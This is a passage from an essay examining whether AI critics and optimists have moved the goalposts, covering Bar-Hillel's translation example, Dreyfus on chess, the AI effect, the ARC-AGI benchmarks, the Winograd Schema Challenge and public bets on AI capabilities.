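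Readers of "The box was in the pen" take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving a translation machine this knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". He added that even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people work out facts that they have never stored. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. He had seen no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

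He realized that a programmer could write a special rule for this one sentence, but he called such a rule "completely arbitrary and ad hoc" because it would fail on the next example. His objection is close to Lakatos's use of "ad hoc" and to the complaint that a model has memorized a test.

The same text is more cautious elsewhere, where Bar-Hillel rules out translation of this quality only for "the foreseeable future". He was wrong about what was imaginable, but seven years earlier he already had a good idea of what would be needed. Bar-Hillel (1953) lists storage for trillions of bits, programs that become more efficient by learning, or some combination of the two. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B come to a little over a trillion bits, all set by training. Nirenburg (1995) quotes another passage in which Bar-Hillel limited his argument to "present day machines" and allowed that the situation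 might soon change.

Bar-Hillel died in 1975, so others have responded for him. In *You, human*, the translator Farrell (2024) tried the story in Italian. GPT-4 chose *penna*, the writing tool, but Google Translate and DeepL chose *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen. Farrell still concluded that Bar-Hillel was right, because John might live on a farm, which makes the sentence ambiguous even for people. But Bar-Hillel's test was to choose between a writing tool and an enclosure, and two programs made the choice he said no program could make. If the sentence were too ambiguous to be a fair test, GPT-4's failure would not count either.

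Farrell took more of a risk with another sentence, which GPT-4 repeatedly failed to translate. It contained *Brian di Nazareth*, the Italian title of the film *Monty Python's Life of Brian*. He added that, if Bar-Hillel was right about inference, no language model will ever be large enough. Anyone can try the sentence on a newer model. But a model could get it right by having memorized the film's Italian title, so success would be weak evidence that it can make the inferences that worried Bar-Hillel.

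The pen sentence now has the same weakness, since people have been quoting it for more than sixty years, usually along with the answer. New examples of the same kind are better evidence. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of common sense in translation named after the sentence.

### What Dreyfus predicted about chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus lost a game of chess to a computer in 1967. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, gives a common version of the story, in which he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) wrote about what chess programs had done and could do at the time. He reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one particular program in October 1960, and he wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess".

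The mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert arranged the 1967 game, which a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT won easily. A newsletter then printed the moves alongside the sentence about amateur chess. Papert reports in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not a prediction. Dreyfus was right about that sentence, but Papert asked whether he would have written it had he known that a strong program was about to appear.

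The rest of the 1965 paper does make predictions. Dreyfus argued that a chess program needs a definition of "danger", and that whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and what stage the game has reached. He predicted that as programmers refined the definition, they would have to define these factors in terms of danger, and the program would loop. At that point, he wrote, the limits become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He put chess among the activities in which digital computers could succeed only to a small extent, and wrote that significant developments would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort".

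Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program, which played creditable tournament chess, was a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it was not the world champion or did not think like a person, he had no reason to call researchers deluded for hoping to reach ordinary human competence. If he said yes, his method of finding the limits of computers had failed in the case he had given the most attention. Papert's memo is hostile and sometimes unkind, but this argument is good, because no new program can refute Dreyfus's forecast until someone defines "significant".

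Dreyfus mentioned the defeat in his 1972 book, "a trifle gracelessly" according to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he also called himself a rank amateur in the book. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, won a more significant victory by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus then stressed that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, unlike everyday life.

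Dreyfus had drawn this distinction by 1965, decades before Deep Blue, so he did not invent it to escape the machine's victory. He thought that some informal activities, including translation, riddles and the recognition of varied patterns, were "totally intractable" for digital computers. His retreat from chess therefore left a claim that later machines could test, and it failed, because image-recognition programs and language models run on digital computers.

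Dreyfus has a partial defense even here. He had quoted with approval the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a computer that works with patterns and vague similarities, and whose components have no simple, easily described functions. This fairly describes a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted that neural networks might succeed where handwritten rules had failed. Dreyfus was right about the rules, but wrong to think that the digital computer was the obstacle, since a digital computer can simulate a neural network.

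### A concession

Hofstadter made a more precise claim in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, in which case it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which played superbly and could do nothing else, was the kind of program his claim ruled out.

In February 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but before it had won a match against him, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as a plane flies without flapping its wings. In 2023 he said that language models had shaken more of his beliefs.

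Hofstadter withdrew his claim that great chess requires general intelligence. One could call this goalpost moving, because he could have kept the claim and called Deep Blue intelligent. But Deep Blue plainly lacked the other abilities he had expected a champion to have.

### Three claims about language models

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. ChatGPT came out that November, and users found that it could answer such questions. Its training text mostly ended in 2021, so that text probably didn't include his example.

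LeCun kept the broader view that text alone gives a model a superficial grasp of the physical world. To make this testable, he had to name physical problems that such models would keep failing. In 2023 he described a ring of seven gears, each meshed with its neighbors, and asked which way one gear turns if someone turns another clockwise. None of them can turn, because the number of gears is odd. GPT-4 solved this for at least some users when they told it to reason step by step. LeCun's table example was false as he stated it. The gear problem was a legitimate refinement, but it also failed. His broader view will remain hard to test until he says what "superficial" excludes.

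Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull published "The False Promise of ChatGPT" in The New York Times in March 2023, and critics have read it in two incompatible ways. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites it as an example of claiming that AI can't do things it can. Gilestro reads it as arguing that no output could show understanding, because of how the system computes.

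Both readings have support, because the essay mixes forecasts with claims about how the models work. Chomsky and his co-authors suggested that a model might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Readers who tried the sentence on chatbots reported that the chatbots understood it. The essay also held that such programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on English and on versions altered by rules that no human language uses, and the models learned the altered versions less well. The linguist Timothy Hunter objected that these experiments did not isolate the contrast that matters most to Chomsky, between rules that depend on sentence structure and rules that depend on word order. An experiment that isolated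 this contrast could still test the claim.

In interviews that spring, Chomsky maintained that we learn nothing about human language from the models' successes. He had held this view of statistical models since long before ChatGPT, so he was not moving the goalposts. A stroke in June 2023 ended his part in the debate.

Marcus has mostly published lists of mistakes. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In 2022 Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog Astral Codex Ten that newer models had stopped making most of the mistakes on such lists. Marcus replied that the examples only illustrated kinds of errors, which he expected systems of this type to keep making, and that developers could train on an example once he had published it.

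The reply is reasonable, and he tested it in public. In December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, he correctly predicted that it would still make foolish mistakes, reason unreliably and invent facts. But he gave no error rate, so his prediction would fit a model that was wrong once in ten questions or once in ten thousand, and it would also fit people. His forecasts became much easier to prove wrong when he offered bets on dated milestones.

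| Claim | Author's response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| A machine must write a sonnet from felt emotion (1949) | None recorded | About mechanism from the start |
| Digital computers will make no significant progress at chess (1965) | "I stated a fact", then a distinction between closed games and everyday life | Evasive about chess, then a narrower claim that took a risk and failed |
| Only a generally intelligent program will beat everyone at chess (1979) | "I used to think chess required thought" | Concession |
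| Text cannot teach a model that an object moves with its table (2022) | A harder puzzle, and the view that the models' grasp is superficial | A narrower claim that took a risk and failed, then a vague one |
| Language models are stuck in a "prehuman or nonhuman phase" (2023) | The models tell us nothing about human language | About mechanism from the start, with some forecasts attached |
| Models like GPT-3 will keep making the same kinds of mistakes (2020) | The examples were never the point | A narrower claim that risked a little |

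None of these authors simply redefined a word so that nothing could count against their claims, although Dreyfus came close with "significant". Pure redefinition appears mainly in arguments by people who had made no earlier claim, such as the critics Turing expected to deny a machine credit for its surprises.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring feature of AI's history. The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who is usually quoted as saying that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later explained that he had said *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet.

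The popular version of Tesler's theorem, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," is about the name of a field. Programs that read printed text were once called AI and are now called ordinary software, and that can happen without anyone being unfair. Tesler's own version was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Anyone who adopted that as a definition would always be right to deny that machines are intelligent.

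Turing had already noticed that when people learn the method behind a machine's performance, which must be mechanical, they think it "really rather base". On one reading this is plain bias. Gilestro compares it to skepticism about New Caledonian crows, which bend wire into hooks and use one tool to fetch another. Skeptics attributed these feats to instinct, then to conditioned reflexes, then to a narrow adaptation, and took decades to accept that crows reason about causes. He also describes a 2025 study in which six language models and a group of people judged the reliability of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time and the people did no better than chance, yet the researchers wrote of the models' "illusion of knowledge".

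He is right that nobody would describe people with those scores that way. But the researchers chose that description because the models seemed to rely on associations between words. That can be tested, for example by rewriting a reliable source in the style of an unreliable one. If the models' judgments held steady, the researchers would have to drop the word "illusion".

On the other reading, people discover that a task was a poor sign of intelligence. Someone who plays chess very well has usually studied for years and can do many other difficult things, so it was sensible to treat chess as a sign of general ability. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Its victory showed that a machine could win by a method people can't use.

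A task is a good sign of intelligence if whoever can do it also tends to have certain other abilities. When a machine succeeds at the task but lacks those abilities, critics have learned that the task is a worse sign than they thought, and they should change their minds about it. When the machine has the other abilities too, critics who still drop the task are probably biased. Chess is clearly an example of the first case. Professional exams are less clear, because a language model that passes a law exam can also summarize a contract and translate it, though perhaps less reliably than its score suggests. A critic who dismisses the exam should say which of a lawyer's abilities the model lacks.

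### Many critics, many goalposts

Gilestro treats the Turing test as the classic example of a shifting threshold. In a 2024 study, judges who talked with GPT-4 took it for a person 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A year later GPT-4.5, given suitable instructions, did better than chance in Turing's original three-way version. Many commentators then said that the test measures only imitation or the ability to deceive.

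But as Gilestro acknowledges, many philosophers had rejected the test long before any machine came close to passing it. In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Someone who has found this argument convincing since 1980 is not moving the goalposts by saying now that the test proves nothing.

Suppose three critics in 1990 each name one thing that machines will never do. Alice picks championship chess, Ben picks good translation and Carla picks proving new theorems. Alice is refuted in 1997, admits it and stops writing about AI. Ben does the same some twenty years later. An observer who listens only to the critics still arguing hears "chess", then "translation", then "theorems", and concludes that the critics keep moving the goalposts. But none of the three changed their claim. The observer is misled because the critics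 whose claims failed left the debate.

Showing that someone moved the goalposts requires comparing what that person said before and after the result. Lakatos judged research programmes rather than people, but "AI skepticism" is not a programme in his sense, because these critics' theories do not share a hard core of central assumptions. Bar-Hillel thought that translation needs knowledge of the world, Dreyfus that explicit rules cannot capture context, and Chomsky that human language rests on inborn grammar. Someone could accept any one of these views and reject the others. One can still ask whether Dreyfus's own programme degenerated.

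Optimists benefit from the same confusion in reverse. Forecasters tend to stop discussing their predictions once the predicted date has passed, so the public hears from those whose dates are still in the future.

### Denials that no capability can touch

Some skeptics don't predict what AI will be unable to do. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, for example, describes AI as "agency without intelligence". As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, intelligence requires working with meanings, and language models statistically process the form of texts, not their meaning, so they lack intelligence however well they perform. Gilestro objects that this is tautological unless someone defends the premise about form and meaning with criteria that evidence could contradict. Otherwise, every success counts as more sophisticated statistics.

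One reply is that conceptual claims are not forecasts, so nobody should expect a benchmark to refute them. For example, "a whale is not a fish" would still be true if whales swam faster. People judge a conceptual claim by whether it is consistent, fits the clear cases and draws a useful distinction. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She might be wrong, but a test score would not show it.

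Gilestro accepts much of this. He considers it legitimate to argue that meaning requires a body or participation in social practices, as long as the claim is about meaning and does not deny that models can do things. He would also drop the charge against Floridi if someone described what a model that engaged with meanings would look like.

His own position is open to the same charge. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of environments, so any system that does this is intelligent by definition. He answers that he is asking rivals to specify their concept, not claiming that his is automatically right. A better defense is that his definition can be tested on a particular model, since the model can fail in environments that are new to it. Floridi's definition could be tested too, if someone found a way to check whether a model's internal states track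 what a text is about or only its wording.

Conceptual claims run into trouble when they rely on forecasts. Floridi's 2023 paper, according to Gilestro, cited the models' brittleness, their mistakes in simple mathematics and their inability to pass the Turing test. As models improved, the argument shifted to their mechanism. Bender likewise makes a factual claim, not just one about the meaning of a term, when she writes that the systems people call AI are all separate and "purpose-built". That claim is hard to reconcile with chatbots that translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems with the same weights.

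Someone who holds that language models lack understanding by definition does not have to predict what the models will be unable to do. But they should not cite the models' mistakes as evidence either, because failures cannot support a claim that no success could count against.

### Failed optimism and failed caution

Optimists were wrong too, and often earlier. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made four forecasts for the next ten years, which Dreyfus quotes. Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this happened by 1967, and the chess forecast took forty years to come true. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert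 would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years.

These forecasts had dates, so anyone could check them, and Dreyfus proposed that researchers meet in November 1967 to do so. The date was most of what Simon had claimed, though people sometimes defend him by saying that he was wrong only about the timing. Without the ten-year limit, he would have predicted only that a computer would become chess champion someday, and no number of weak programs could have refuted that. Dropping a date after it has passed is goalpost moving, just like adding a condition that nobody can check.

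Cautious forecasts can be just as wrong. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

A 2.3% forecast does not mean "never", and one surprise does not refute it, because events with that probability should happen about once in 43 times. Any single miss is therefore easy to excuse. It is more informative to compare rival forecasters. If someone else had given the event a 50% chance, the result would be strong evidence in that person's favor, because they had rated it about 22 times as likely, though it takes a few such results to tell whose judgment is better in general. Williams thinks the record so far favors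 people who expected fast progress, and cites a 2021 scenario in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the years up to 2026 and got much of it right. But many people wrote scenarios in 2021, and readers in 2026 remember the ones that came true. A fairer comparison would use forecasts that a tournament collected from everybody beforehand, as the one in 2022 did.

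## Can the goalposts be fixed in advance?

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament submitted dated forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad before anyone knew the result, so it was possible to see afterward who had been wrong. People who argue about AI have also committed themselves in advance by publishing tests and betting money. Published tests and bets make it harder to revise a claim without anyone noticing, but they don't guarantee that the chosen test measures the ability people have in mind.

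### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought AI researchers kept choosing poor tests because they had never properly defined intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task shows little by itself, because a developer can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent by this definition.

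The definition gave Chollet a reply to people who complain about the AI effect. A person has to learn chess, but a chess program's skill reflects the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it. He concluded that no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn many new skills.

He then built a test to fit the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three pairs of colored grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to find the rule that turns the inputs into the outputs and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, the inputs contain several small shapes and the output is the shape that appears most often. In another, a diagonal line has to continue until it hits a red obstacle and then bounce off. The puzzles use no language and require only knowledge that Chollet considered close to innate, such as that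 objects persist and can be counted. The test had 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule, and he kept 200 private.

Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to make progress on the puzzles. He expected that a program that solved them as well as people do could learn a wide range of ordinary tasks from a few demonstrations. He called his claims about such a program "highly speculative", said they might prove entirely wrong, and planned public contests to find out whether some unintelligent shortcut could solve the puzzles.

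### Three versions of the test

GPT-3 solved none of the ARC puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. Developers had increased the scale of training enormously over those years, so people who thought scale alone would produce general reasoning should have expected a much better score. This is the kind of prediction Lakatos asked for. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. It had trained on the public puzzles but was scored on different ones. Chollet wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

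The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The puzzles have the same format as before, but their rules take more steps to work out. ARC Prize introduced them on its website with the words "Scale is not enough". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the leading models solved about 1% at first and that the winner of that year's contest reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

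Small, cheap systems now do well too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open model with no internet access. Several copies of the model write and test programs that turn the input grids into the output grids. Chollet recommended this general approach in 2019, although he thought researchers would first have to write a special programming language for it by hand.

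ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and how to win. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a typical person who finished the same level (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). If the person took 10 moves and the model took 100, the model would get (10/100)², or 1%. In practice, the Foundation saves money by stopping a model that has used five times as many moves as a person, so any level that a model finishes earns at least 4%. The best model at release scored 0.5%, so models rarely got past the first levels, which are deliberately easy.

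| Version | Typical time for people | Leading models near release | Best scores, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 30 seconds a puzzle | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 5 minutes a puzzle | About 1% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | A few minutes for most games | 0.5% | 100%, or 81.2% under the standard setup |

The latest figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except for the 81.2%, which Faisal reports for Claude Fable 5.2. The two scores for ARC-AGI-3 reflect a dispute over how to run the test. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed its model's poor results on the official harness, the software that passes each position to the model and sends back its move. OpenAI turned on one setting that let the model keep its reasoning from move to move and another that condensed long histories. With these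 settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

This is the familiar excuse that the prompt was bad, but OpenAI had tested it by changing the supposed cause and measuring the effect. The ARC Prize Foundation then ran its own comparison on a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning.

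The Foundation originally ruled out special harnesses because someone who knows the games can build the solutions into the software. In its tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's settings were not written for these games, so that reason for the rule does not apply to them. The Foundation now publishes both scores. It changed its practice after seeing the results, but anyone can still use the score from the original conditions.

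### Is it a research programme or a moving target?

gus1365199 argues that the successive versions are not goalpost moving. On this view they resemble a progressive research programme, because each one sets out in advance what the next ability would look like if a model had it. Someone determined to deny that AI is intelligent would only add a new denial after each success.

A serious objection is that how a designer selects puzzles can determine the result. If a designer writes a thousand puzzles and keeps the ones that people solve and current models fail, current models will predictably score low on the finished test. The designer will find such puzzles as long as people and models differ in any way. Someone could equally keep the tasks that models pass and people fail, such as summarizing a thousand pages in a minute, and conclude that people lack general intelligence. The Foundation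 itself calls the gap it wants to measure "definitionally a moving target".

The objection is weaker if the designers keep the same definition, say what they expect, and choose tasks that ordinary people find easy. The Foundation now defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, which is close to the definition in Chollet's 2019 paper. That paper also suggested an interactive version that would score solvers by how much feedback they needed, five years before o3. But the games also require players to work out their own goals, which the 2019 definition does not mention.

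The Foundation also chose beforehand which kind of efficiency to measure. Its *ARC-AGI-3* report lists data, time, computation and risk, and uses the number of moves as a proxy for all of them. This choice matters now because GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. Its run cost around $300 a game, whereas the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A critic could rightly say that people are still far more efficient in money, but that is a new claim, and the critic should say what price would refute it before prices fall.

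The designers mostly knew each version of the benchmark would have low initial scores before they published it, so those scores barely count as predictions. Their expectations about later results are a better test. ARC Prize admits that it expected models to need many more moves than people even when they won, but once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

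The Foundation's explanation of why models beat the earlier versions also led to a new test. It suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on enormous numbers of generated look-alike puzzles. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors these puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor ARC-AGI. This shows that the model had learned the format, but it doesn't show that its score depended on look-alikes. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes a more direct check for ARC-AGI-1, which tests whether a model that solves a puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation made the private games fundamentally different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less. That was a legitimate refinement of the memorization objection, and models passed the harder test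 within six months.

The ARC-AGI series has drifted away from puzzles that are easy for people. The average time per puzzle rose tenfold between the first version and the second. The Foundation says people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Most may have failed at some of the games. Faisal reports that a fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can create genuinely new ideas. If most people can't do that on demand either, a low score will no longer show that models lack something people have.

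Chollet offered a way for the ARC-AGI series to end. When o3's scores came out in December 2024, he wrote that we will know general intelligence has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Models took about five years to score near the top of the first version, about fifteen months for the second and less than six months for the third. By his rule, this trend is evidence that the gap between people and AI is closing. When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, which is fair, since a test can be necessary without being sufficient. But if failures always count against models and successes never count in their favor, the tests can support only one conclusion. Chollet's rule prevents this as long as the Foundation uses only tasks that ordinary people find easy.

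### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern had less success at fixing a criterion. Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a better test of intelligence than Turing's. A typical question asks what is too big in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. People find such questions trivial, and the designers tried to choose sentences that a program couldn't solve by counting which words usually occur together. They suggested that a machine that answered a series of these questions correctly would very probably be thinking.

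In a 2016 contest the best program got 58%, not much better than guessing. By 2019, language models trained further on similar sentences were getting more than 90%. Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and two others then published "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", which accepted that the test had been beaten and concluded that it had not measured common sense as intended.

Researchers had good reasons to conclude that passing the Winograd test did not show common sense. Models that passed still made elementary mistakes elsewhere, and other researchers had found that word associations favored the right answer in some of the sentences. Both points can be checked without knowing how any model scored on the test. Chollet had less to withdraw when models beat ARC-AGI-1, because he had warned from the start that the test might allow shortcuts. The conclusion about the Winograd test doesn't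 settle whether later models have common sense. Someone who denies today that they do has to name questions that people answer easily and current models get wrong.

### Three bets

A bet requires two people who disagree to settle on the same criterion. In June 2022, Scott Alexander and a commenter called Vitor bet $100 on whether image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander thought a few months of research would fix this. Vitor replied that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a fully intelligent machine.

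They wrote down five prompts. One was for a stained-glass image of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's beak. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least one picture was correct "in every particular" for at least three of the prompts, and Gwern Branwen would judge any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won with pictures from Google's Imagen. As he recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who runs a company that rates AI output, had his staff check the three pictures. They accepted only one. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the farmer's basketball was more orange than red. Alexander had moved the goalposts in his own favor by relaxing the "every particular" requirement once he had pictures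 that nearly met it. He withdrew the claim. In January 2024, Chen's team gave DALL-E 3 two out of five, which angered people who had bet on the outcome in prediction markets.

On the agreed date, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right on the first attempt, and Gwern ruled that Alexander had won. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* had joked that a strict judge might not find the basketball red enough, but Gwern counted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

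The result refutes Vitor's view that the problem was as hard as building a fully intelligent machine, unless 4o counts as one. It doesn't show that the model could follow any instruction. The five prompts had been public for three years, so new prompts of the same kind would have been a cleaner test. 4o also failed a harder prompt from Alexander, which asked for a fox holding a basketball and reading a newspaper while a raven on its shoulder held a key. Alexander suggested that the model was like a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, admitted that he couldn't prove this, and offered to bet on it.

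In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet with Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI. Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. Barnett wins if an AI gets at least an A− on five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029, according to his summary of the terms in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

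GPT-4 came out two months later and scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan writes in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he first suspected his blog post about the exam had entered the training data, but friends told him it had not. He then tested for memorization by giving GPT-4 an exam from a new course, for which no earlier exams of his existed, and it got the highest score. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he accepted the result as "the real deal," years before the bet's deadline.

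The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is more ambitious and still open. They agreed on ten tasks in December 2024, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000). Early forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17% chance.

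The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and learning almost any new video game within hours. The three hardest are writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and making a Nobel-caliber discovery, all with little or no human involvement. The list has only seven other tasks, so Brundage needs AI to do at least one of these three even if it does all the others.

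The two men have already had to clarify the wording. They specified that obituaries should match the length and quality of those in The New York Times. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they narrowed a task about translating proofs into a form that computers can check. It now covers only proofs that rely on mathematics already in computer libraries, and a program passes if it translates 20 out of 20. They made these changes openly and years before the deadline, so neither man could know which side the changes would help.

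Faisal reports that ARC Prize cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The judges would still have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and whether Alpöge's part exceeds "little or no human involvement". Marcus has also made a forecast that needed less judgment. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

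### What the loser owes

Anyone who fixes a criterion in advance is guessing what will demonstrate an ability, and the guess can be wrong. Caplan used exams because he thought AI was overrated in general. He could reasonably accept that GPT-4 gets top marks and still doubt that it will transform the economy, because a student's grade predicts performance at work better than a program's grade does. Someone else might bet that no model will soon solve half of a set of competition problems, lose, and then find that many of the problems only require putting numbers into a formula. It would be foolish to keep treating that set as a measure of mathematical talent just because the bet was about it.

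The loser should still admit that the prediction was false as stated, and pointing out a flaw in the test, even a real one, doesn't do that. People should be able to check the flaw without knowing who won, as they could with the word associations in the Winograd sentences. The flaw must also count against earlier results that favored the loser. A skeptic who cited models' low ARC-AGI scores as proof that they couldn't reason can't call the puzzles a poor measure now that models solve them, unless the skeptic also withdraws the earlier argument.

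The loser should then state a new criterion, including what would count as losing again, before the next result is in. If no one can think of a good one, it is more honest to say so and hold the belief less confidently. Repeated losses matter even when each excuse is good. Someone who has had to replace three criteria in three years has learned that their sense of what machines can't do is unreliable, and should expect the fourth to fail sooner than their intuition suggests.

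The winner of a bet should also claim only what the bet was about, and not present an easy criterion as the whole disagreement. Alexander has long held that real understanding is deeper pattern matching. The five pictures fit that view, but they also fit the view that image generators improved at a limited skill.

### Experiments that opponents design together

Opponents can also design an experiment together, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness did this on a large scale, agreeing beforehand on what each theory predicted. One theory ties consciousness mainly to activity at the back of the brain, and the other to information being broadcast widely, with a central role for the front of the brain. Other laboratories then recorded brain activity in 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted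 important predictions of both theories. As Lakatos would have expected, neither side gave up its theory, but both now have publicly documented failed predictions to explain.

The dispute over memorization has no equally prominent example, although the argument about letter-string analogies would be a good candidate. Webb's group and Lewis and Mitchell spent years answering each other's papers, and each experiment left out a control that the other side wanted. Together they could choose the alphabets, decide whether models may run code, test people on the same problems, and record each side's predictions. They could also agree in advance on whether a solver that counts positions has made an analogy, since more data won't settle that question.

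## Do machine proofs of open problems settle the matter?

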